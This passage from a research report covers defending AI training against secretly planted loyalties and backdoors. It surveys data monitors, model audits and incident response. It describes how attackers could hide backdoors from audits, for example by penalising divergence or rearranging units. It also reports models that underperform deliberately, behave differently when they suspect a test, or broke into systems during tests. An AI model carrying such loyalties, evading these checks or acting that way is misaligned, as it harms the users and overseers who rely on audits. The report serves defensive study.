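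Once auditors suspected a particular politician, though, they could test that suspicion. When they knew the condition and tried different politicians, the fixed methods produced loyal behaviour in 18% of answers about the real beneficiary and in 4% to 8% of answers about four other politicians.

The data monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, did better with its 100 random training samples at each level of dilution.

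| Tampered share of the data | Samples with the top rating | Tampered samples among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

This monitor found tampered examples at every level, but the counts are very small. One tampered example out of three flagged is compatible with a true precision anywhere from 6% to 79%. Precision also doesn't measure how many tampered examples the monitor missed, and the paper does not report recall, which was probably between a third and a half.

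It also gave the top rating to two sound samples each time, a false positive rate of about 2%. At that rate and 40% recall, the monitor would flag about 12,000 tampered examples and 19,400 sound ones in case B, so more than a third of its flags would be correct. In case A, it would flag 100 tampered examples and about 20,000 sound ones, and a reviewer would have to read about 600 flags, which takes ten hours, for a 95% chance of finding a tampered example.

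Those figures assume tampering this blatant. Lamerton and Roger argued in an earlier post that finding even one such transcript should trigger a full investigation. They also warned that an attacker could craft data to evade such a monitor entirely. Experiments with harmless-looking examples suggest this is possible.

The behavioural audits were difficult too, because the loyalty was fragile. The models acted on it much less often in Petri's improvised conversations than in conversations designed to elicit it. In 300 Petri audits of the diluted models, the loyalty appeared three times, always when the auditor already had all the information. A loyalty that rarely activates is hard to find but also does less harm. An attacker with better data could make one that activates more reliably, which would be more dangerous and perhaps easier to detect.

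In January 2026, before these results came out, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. That guess now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties, at least in small models. The largest model Lamerton and Roger tested had 32 billion parameters.

### The cost of searching for an unknown beneficiary

Auditors who don't know whom a model favours could try every possible beneficiary under every possible condition and look for a pair that gets an unusual response. With 100 beneficiaries, 100 conditions and 20 trials of each pair, they would need

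100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 trials

Lamerton and Roger call this kind of search computationally prohibitive for even a moderately broad set of candidates. A leading AI company could probably afford 200,000 trials, which would cost $200,000 assuming a dollar per trial. But a list of 100 beneficiaries would not cover the world's heads of government, let alone executives, parties and companies. With 2,000 beneficiaries and 500 conditions, the search would take 20 million trials.

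Twenty trials of each pair may also be too few. Suppose an innocent model gives a loyal-looking answer in 5% of trials, and auditors investigate any pair that produces at least five such answers. About 26 of the 10,000 pairs will reach that threshold by chance, which is few enough to investigate. A loyalty that activates in half of the trials will almost certainly reach it. One that activates in 15%, as in the most active of the diluted models when Petri was given full information, will reach it only about one time in six.

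A suspicious dataset can make the search much smaller. Suppose a monitor's flags mostly concern three politicians and five kinds of situation. The auditors then need only

3 × 5 × 20 = 300 trials

Auditors could run 200 trials of each pair of politician and condition instead of 20, which would reveal a much weaker loyalty, and still need only 3,000 trials in total. If the flags point to one politician but not to a condition, testing all 100 conditions on the original list takes 2,000 trials, at 20 each. So flags too weak to justify rejecting a dataset can still be very useful to auditors.

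When nothing has been flagged, auditors can start with the people who would gain from a loyal model and could have influenced its training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this makes secret loyalties easier to defend against than emergent misalignment, because a loyalty has to serve someone in particular.

### Audits of model internals in 2026

Access to a model's internals might reveal a loyalty without this search, since the model must represent its beneficiary somewhere. Results so far are mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which is about probes for sabotage and deception, cites some comparisons in which probes matched or beat black-box monitors on many tasks, and others in which internals-based methods gave an auditing agent no advantage.

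*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the behaviour.

With ordinary chat, at least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target to complete as raw text. Tools that use the target's internals helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly in concealment, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Some agents ignored useful evidence, and others followed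 false leads. Counting an investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses is right also overstates how well an auditor would do in practice, because the auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a different known behaviour, and then train a single small add-on that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. When they attach the add-on to a new model from the same base, the model often describes behaviours that the add-on's training never covered. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of AuditBench investigations, about the same as the best black-box tool.

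The add-on also worked against an attack that input reviewers might miss. Nine models had learned, from training data that was either harmless or encrypted, to give encoded answers to harmful requests. Software listed the five most likely behaviours based on each model's answers, and the list included the real one in 57.8% of attempts.

The add-on's main weakness is false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform deliberately, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not. On a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game, it revealed 16 of 52 planted habits but never the objective behind them. It also works less well on inherited behaviour. Two test models described their hidden behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour was new, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had it. A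 loyalty inherited from an earlier generation of models would therefore be harder to detect this way.

Reviewers can also compare a fine-tuned model with the checkpoint it started from. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate the main differences in the weights into ranked lists of words. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should rank near the top. Their best method put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, without using the training data or the trigger. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it in the lists. All their models also came from one small base model with 4 billion parameters.

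An attacker can also prepare for this kind of comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised the model during training for departing from the original on ordinary prompts, which hid backdoors from methods that compare activations or outputs. They also rearranged the model's internal units, which hid backdoors from methods that compare weights. No method withstood both tricks.

Success rates in all these experiments depend on the test models as well as the tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded more often when a model's outputs more readily described its planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). A company that tests its auditors on models that readily describe their biases will overestimate how well those auditors would do on a model that rarely does.

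### Where to put most of the effort

The case for focusing post-training review on inputs is that it can stop tampering before it affects a model, and its findings are easier to act on. Reviewers can trace a tampered example through its provenance record, whereas a suspicious answer from a finished model could come from anywhere in its training. Input review also depends less on guessing who the tampering is meant to benefit. Lamerton and Roger's monitor picked out tampered samples by how concerning they looked, while their behavioural audits found nothing until somebody named the beneficiary.

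In its note on research directions, Forethought similarly expects that audits will ultimately not be enough unless the company also keeps a tamper-proof record of everything the model trained on. It recommends relying on audits alone only while the company builds that record.

The case for concentrating on the model is that auditors examine what the company will release, regardless of how the tampering got in. Input reviewers cannot see a dataset that bypassed the records, and they may approve data that looks harmless. Anthropic notes that the data responsible for a bad motive might be extremely rare, or that no particular data might be responsible. Input review also takes far more reading. Random sampling in case A can take 200 hours, while Treutlein and colleagues' auditor needed two hours for five models.

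However, those two hours were enough only because the saboteurs did not try to hide. Better security also closes some of the gaps in input review more reliably than an audit. If someone swaps in a different model before release, comparing its hash with that of the approved checkpoint will almost certainly reveal the swap, while an audit might miss it.

Another problem with audits is that a model may behave well when it suspects a test. Input review mostly avoids this problem because a dataset doesn't change when someone reads it. Anthropic used its translation tool to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. They appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned its suspicions, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. In ordinary use, the figure was below 1%.

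The case for reviewing inputs is therefore stronger when a company has reliable records. A company without them has to rely on audits for now, so Forethought would put about 55% of new research effort into companies that audit without tracking their data, and only about 40% into those that do both. It thinks companies are most likely to lack the records if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years.

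Even a company with good records should not spend all its review time on inputs, because the benefit of reading random examples can fall quickly. In case B, a reviewer who recognises tampered examples has a 95% chance of finding one within two hours, so another 38 hours can add at most five percentage points. In case A, 40 hours of random reading gives only a 45% chance of finding one. In both cases, the reviewer would probably do more good by spending the later hours on examples flagged by a screen or on auditing the model.

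### Combining the two checks

Banerjee and Aarne treat data auditing and model auditing as complementary and consider both significantly underdeveloped. The two work best together when each can use the other's findings. Input reviewers can give model auditors a list of the people, organisations and situations that came up in flagged examples, including those whose flags they dismissed. Model auditors who notice an odd behaviour can search the saved training data for its cause, as the successful agents did in the 2025 game.

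Leads can also narrow an investigation too much. In the AuditBench experiments, agents that read Petri's summaries of a model questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents without summaries, and they missed some behaviours that ordinary chat would have revealed. A company could give the reviewers' leads to one group of auditors and have a second group start without them.

Comparing checkpoints can help verify the manifest. If the approved changes since the last checkpoint concern only Python and chemistry, but a comparison of the weights reveals a politician's name, then either the approved data contains something reviewers missed or the run used unapproved data. Input controls can also catch someone trying to defeat the comparison. Rearranging a finished model's units changes its hash, and a penalty for departing from the original model has to appear in the run configuration.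 But many legitimate runs use a similar penalty, so its presence would be weak evidence of evasion.

Input review and a model audit offer less protection together if they tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose review misses 40% of attacks and the audit misses 50%. If the failures are independent, 20% of attacks get past both. But if the audit misses 80% of the attacks that review missed, 32% get past both. The audit still misses half of all attacks in the second case, because it misses only 30% of those that review catches, so a company that measured each check separately would not notice the difference.

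There are several reasons to expect this overlap. The same AI model may screen the data and run the audit, and if it is secretly loyal, it could overlook the same evidence both times. An insider may know how both checks work and design an attack to evade them, so Forethought suggests that companies may need to keep some details of their audits from most staff. A rare trigger can also help an attacker evade both checks, since a simple backdoor needs few tampered examples and an auditor is unlikely to stumble on the trigger.

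Hiding a more complex loyalty from an audit of the trained model may make the attack easier to find in the training data. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples that showed the model when not to act on the loyalty, it also encouraged extreme acts on behalf of other politicians in 19% of test conversations, compared with at most 1% for the main models. An attacker who wants the loyalty to stay narrow may therefore need to submit more data, although the extra examples look harmless because the model refuses in all of them.

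A company can measure how much reviewing training inputs and testing the trained model overlap by planting complete attacks in test runs and applying both checks to each one. Each attack requires training a separate model, so the company will probably have too few results for a precise estimate.

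## What to do when review raises an alarm

Most alarms will be false, and most of the real ones will come from honest mistakes. But nobody knows at first which kind an alarm is, so a company needs a procedure that limits damage quickly without treating anyone as guilty.

### Holding a change or pausing a run

If the model has not yet trained on the suspicious material, the reviewer can withhold approval, which does little more than delay the run. Someone with access to the sealed list of planted examples should check it straight away, since the reviewer may have flagged a test.

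A run in progress needs a faster decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule for the most urgent security alerts. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default is worth copying because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But OpenAI wrote the rule for models that might break into other systems. Half an hour is rarely enough to clear a suspicious dataset, so a company that applied the rule unchanged to training data would pause the run for nearly every alarm.

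Letting a run continue during an investigation can lose less training time than pausing it. If the investigation takes 24 hours, a pause loses 24 hours of training whatever the outcome. If the company instead continues the run and quarantines every later checkpoint, it loses those hours only if the alarm was real. Continuing is reasonable for supervised fine-tuning on text, but in reinforcement learning the model may be using tools while it trains, so a pause is safer. People also become less willing to discard a run as it progresses, which is a reason to set a deadline for any investigation that leaves the run going.

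A company can also pause part of its training. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off pending manual review. Removing an environment changes the combined reward, so the reduced run needs its own approved manifest.

### Preserving records and choosing investigators

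Investigators should copy the evidence before they question the author. They need the dataset as the author submitted it and as the model received it, the manifest, the approval and login records, the instructions given to any model that generated data, and the current checkpoint. They should also suspend any scheduled deletion of these records.

For reinforcement learning, the company should keep the text of the model's responses as well as their hashes. A hash can confirm that a recovered file is genuine but cannot recreate a lost one. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tried to trace a behaviour in a small model to the responses it was learned from. The training logs contained only hashes, so Nautiyal had to study newly generated responses instead. One training run had also silently continued from an interrupted attempt, which mixed checkpoints from the two. Nautiyal caught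 this by checking whether each run had started fresh and produced the expected number of responses.

The investigators should come from outside the author's team, and the approvers should not lead the investigation because they would be judging their own decision. Outsiders can also check the conclusions, which makes it harder for a company to talk itself into a reassuring answer. After OpenAI discovered that graders had seen some of its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, it published its analysis as *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The company found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with these conclusions.

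### Error or intent

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 harmful changes is deliberate. Investigators find a clue that is 20 times as common in sabotage as in honest mistakes, such as a description that does not match the change. The odds of sabotage are then

(1/999) × 20 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. A second clue of the same strength raises the probability to about 29%, but only if the two are independent. A misleading description and an upload at 3 a.m. might both be the result of one deadline.

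Investigators can get stronger evidence by comparing the author's explanation with the logs, since a fluent explanation is weak evidence for or against the author. They can check whether the author tested drafts against the final screen, whether several odd changes favour the same person, and whether somebody else could have used the author's login.

The company should fix the model without waiting to find out whether the slant was deliberate, because the model learns the same thing either way. Intent matters more when the company then searches for other changes, because a saboteur may have made several and chosen them to look unrelated.

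### Finding related changes

Investigators can start with everything that the person linked to the suspicious examples wrote, approved or could edit. They can then widen the search to examples that came from the same model or template, or that would benefit the same party.

The first search can easily be too narrow, as Anthropic found when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The AI agents doing the search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Simple checks for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This second search found all four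 known incidents again and no others as serious.

Checking whether a search finds the known cases again is a good way to test it, but the evidence is weak when there are only four. A search with 47% recall would still find all four about 5% of the time.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Sometimes the alarm is a strange behaviour, and investigators have to work out what caused it. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. Staff then compared training responses to the same tasks that did and didn't mention such creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward for the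 Nerdy style unintentionally tended to favour the responses that mentioned them.

Goblins are easy to count, whereas a slight warmth towards one politician is not. For behaviours without a telltale word, attribution software looks for examples that push the model in the same direction as the behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* does this for preference data by comparing two differences in the model's activations:

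score = cos(b, d)

Here b is the average change in the model's responses from before to after training, on prompts that bring out the behaviour, and d is the difference between the preferred and rejected responses in one training example. A score near 1 means the example pushes the model towards the behaviour.

Goodfire's researchers tested this on OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had begun to obey harmful requests if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They removed the 30,000 highest-scoring of the 378,000 examples and retrained the model from the checkpoint before it was trained on this dataset, which reduced the behaviour by 63%. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, while a language-model judge cost $500 and did less well. Removing everything written by the four worst of the 20 models that had generated the data reduced the behaviour by 84%.

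Results are also good when someone has planted the bad examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that found 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones with nearly 100% precision. However, the harmful examples made up 5% of that dataset, which is 200 times the tampered share in case A.

The same approach can fail badly on broader traits. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove habits such as presenting both sides or telling users that their feelings are valid. They deleted the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked as most responsible, then retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting 10% of the data did not make the model say it less. Training on coding problems alone also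 produced many of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits, and that training on almost any assistant data makes the model act as that character.

The study's methods worked on a dataset that mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A language-model judge found 97% of the risky examples, and removing what it flagged cut the resulting misalignment from 18.7% to zero. The study used a small adapter and a 1% sample of the original data, so a full-scale run might behave differently.

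Tracing a behaviour to the training that caused it is even harder in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal secretly gave a small model extra reward for answering a nonsense word with a particular code, then tried to identify the responses that had earned it. Ranking training steps only by the size of their updates, without considering behaviour, matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. For single responses, the main method scored between 0.45 and 0.63 over five repetitions, where 0.5 is chance, and repeating the test on the same checkpoint could reverse the result.

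A retraining experiment showed the cause much more clearly. In a closely matched earlier setup, leaving out the rewarded responses reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other responses had no effect. Investigators should therefore use attribution scores to choose what to test, and retraining to establish the cause. They should not treat a high score as evidence against the person who wrote the example.

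### Why deleting the data is not enough

A model's final weights are its starting weights plus every update it has received:

final weights = w₀ + u₁(w₀) + u₂(w₁) + u₃(w₂) + …

Deleting a file after the model has trained on it doesn't change the model's weights. Subtracting the bad updates doesn't work either, because every later update depended on weights that the bad ones had changed. Further training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor, but investigators who don't know the trigger can't confirm that the backdoor is gone.

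| When the company finds the problem | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Before the model trains on the data | Remove or replace the data and review the new version |
| During the run, with the first bad step known | Return to the last checkpoint before that step, fix the inputs and resume |
| After later training stages | Return to a checkpoint before the tampering and repeat every later stage |
| With no checkpoint it can trust | Retrain from the last stage it can vouch for, or from the beginning |

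In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" and adding excessive disclaimers. The notes had spread to other tasks from environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned either habit, and changed the environments because the model would probably have learned both habits again otherwise.

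The loss was only three days because the model's own text gave the problem away, which a saboteur would try to prevent.

### How often to save checkpoints and how long to keep them

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 12 hours and tampered data enters at hour 100. The last clean checkpoint is from hour 96. If reviewers discover the tampering at hour 130, the company has to discard 34 hours of training:

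(130 − 100) + (100 − 96) = 30 + 4

The company would lose the 30 hours of training after the tampering however often it saved checkpoints. It loses the other 4 hours, which are sound training, only because it has no closer checkpoint. With checkpoints every 12 hours, this extra loss cannot exceed 12 hours. If nobody notices the tampering for 90 days, the company loses 2,160 hours plus the same 4. Detecting tampering sooner is therefore much more useful than saving checkpoints more often.

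The calculation assumes that the hour-96 checkpoint still exists. A company that kept only the latest 14 checkpoints would delete it within about a week. To save storage, the company could instead keep every checkpoint for two weeks and one a week after that, along with those from the start and end of each training stage. For a 90-day run, this leaves about 40 checkpoints instead of 180. For an old problem, the extra training lost could then reach a week, which is small compared with the months the company would have to repeat anyway. Each checkpoint should include the optimiser's state (the running averages that set the size of each update), or the run cannot resume exactly.

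Investigators also need to find the first bad step. If the manifest does not reveal it, they can test the checkpoint halfway through the run for the behaviour and keep halving the remaining interval. Eight tests are enough for 180 checkpoints. But a behaviour usually becomes visible some time after the tampering begins, so they should go back to a checkpoint before the first one that shows it.

### Models that learned from the affected model

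Returning one model to a clean checkpoint does not fix other models that have already trained on its outputs. OpenAI had reused model-written responses as fine-tuning data, and a search of GPT-5.5's data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and some of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 was released without the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt telling the model to avoid the words.

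Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points to evidence that goals and values can pass to the next model through written reasoning, even when researchers filter against some of them. The paper cites this evidence in response to the objection that only skills would pass, since companies mostly reuse answers because they are correct.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in ordinary preference data. During preference training, the rate at which OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32%, although the data contained no examples of this behaviour. Much of the data paired preferred answers from a large Qwen model with rejected answers from a small one, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.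 Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%.

Removing up to 60,000 examples with Goodfire's method had little effect, because the signal was spread over the whole dataset. The teachers and the student also came from different model families, so a company cannot limit its checks to models that share a base with the affected one. It should list every model that trained on the affected model's answers, preferences or scores, and audit those in use first. It should also re-review any code, environments and filters that the affected model wrote.

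This work grows with every month of delay. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company that discovers after nine months that its coding agent has been planting security holes. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and its customers have to rebuild years of software because they cannot tell which parts are safe.

### Treating the author fairly

The author is usually innocent, so the company should treat them as probably innocent from the first message. It can write "This dataset is on hold while we check it," which is accurate and doesn't accuse anyone. If random audits and planted tests make holds common, colleagues will be less likely to see a hold as a sign of wrongdoing.

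Investigators may have to suspend the author's write access for a few days. If they do, they should also suspend it for everyone else who could have made the change, including its approvers. All of them should keep their pay and continue their other work. Once the records are safe, investigators should show the author the evidence and give them a chance to explain it, preferably with a colleague present. The author often knows the data best and may solve the problem quickly.

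Only a few people need to know whom the investigation concerns. Someone outside the author's management should decide whether there was misconduct. If there was none, the company should say so in writing to everyone who knew of the suspicion. Engineers who expect an honest mistake to damage their careers will be slower to report one, so the company will discover more problems late.

### Protecting the reviewer who objects

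A reviewer who stops a run may delay the company's work by days and turn out to be wrong. If that harms the reviewer's pay or prospects, others will learn to keep quiet. The company should judge an objection by what the reviewer knew at the time, and the author's managers should have no say in the reviewer's appraisal.

Those managers also should not be able to end the hold or replace the reviewer. Two people from outside the author's team could make that decision, record their reasons, and attach the reviewer's full objection. The reviewer need not agree, since one stubborn person could otherwise block a sound change indefinitely. But if an executive is pressing for release, the reviewer needs a direct route to the board or an outside assessor.

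Retaliation is often hard to prove in a single case. A company could compare the promotions and departures of reviewers who have raised alarms with those of other reviewers, and give the results to its board each year. The comparison would be rough if there were few reviewers, but it might reveal a pattern that no single reviewer could show.
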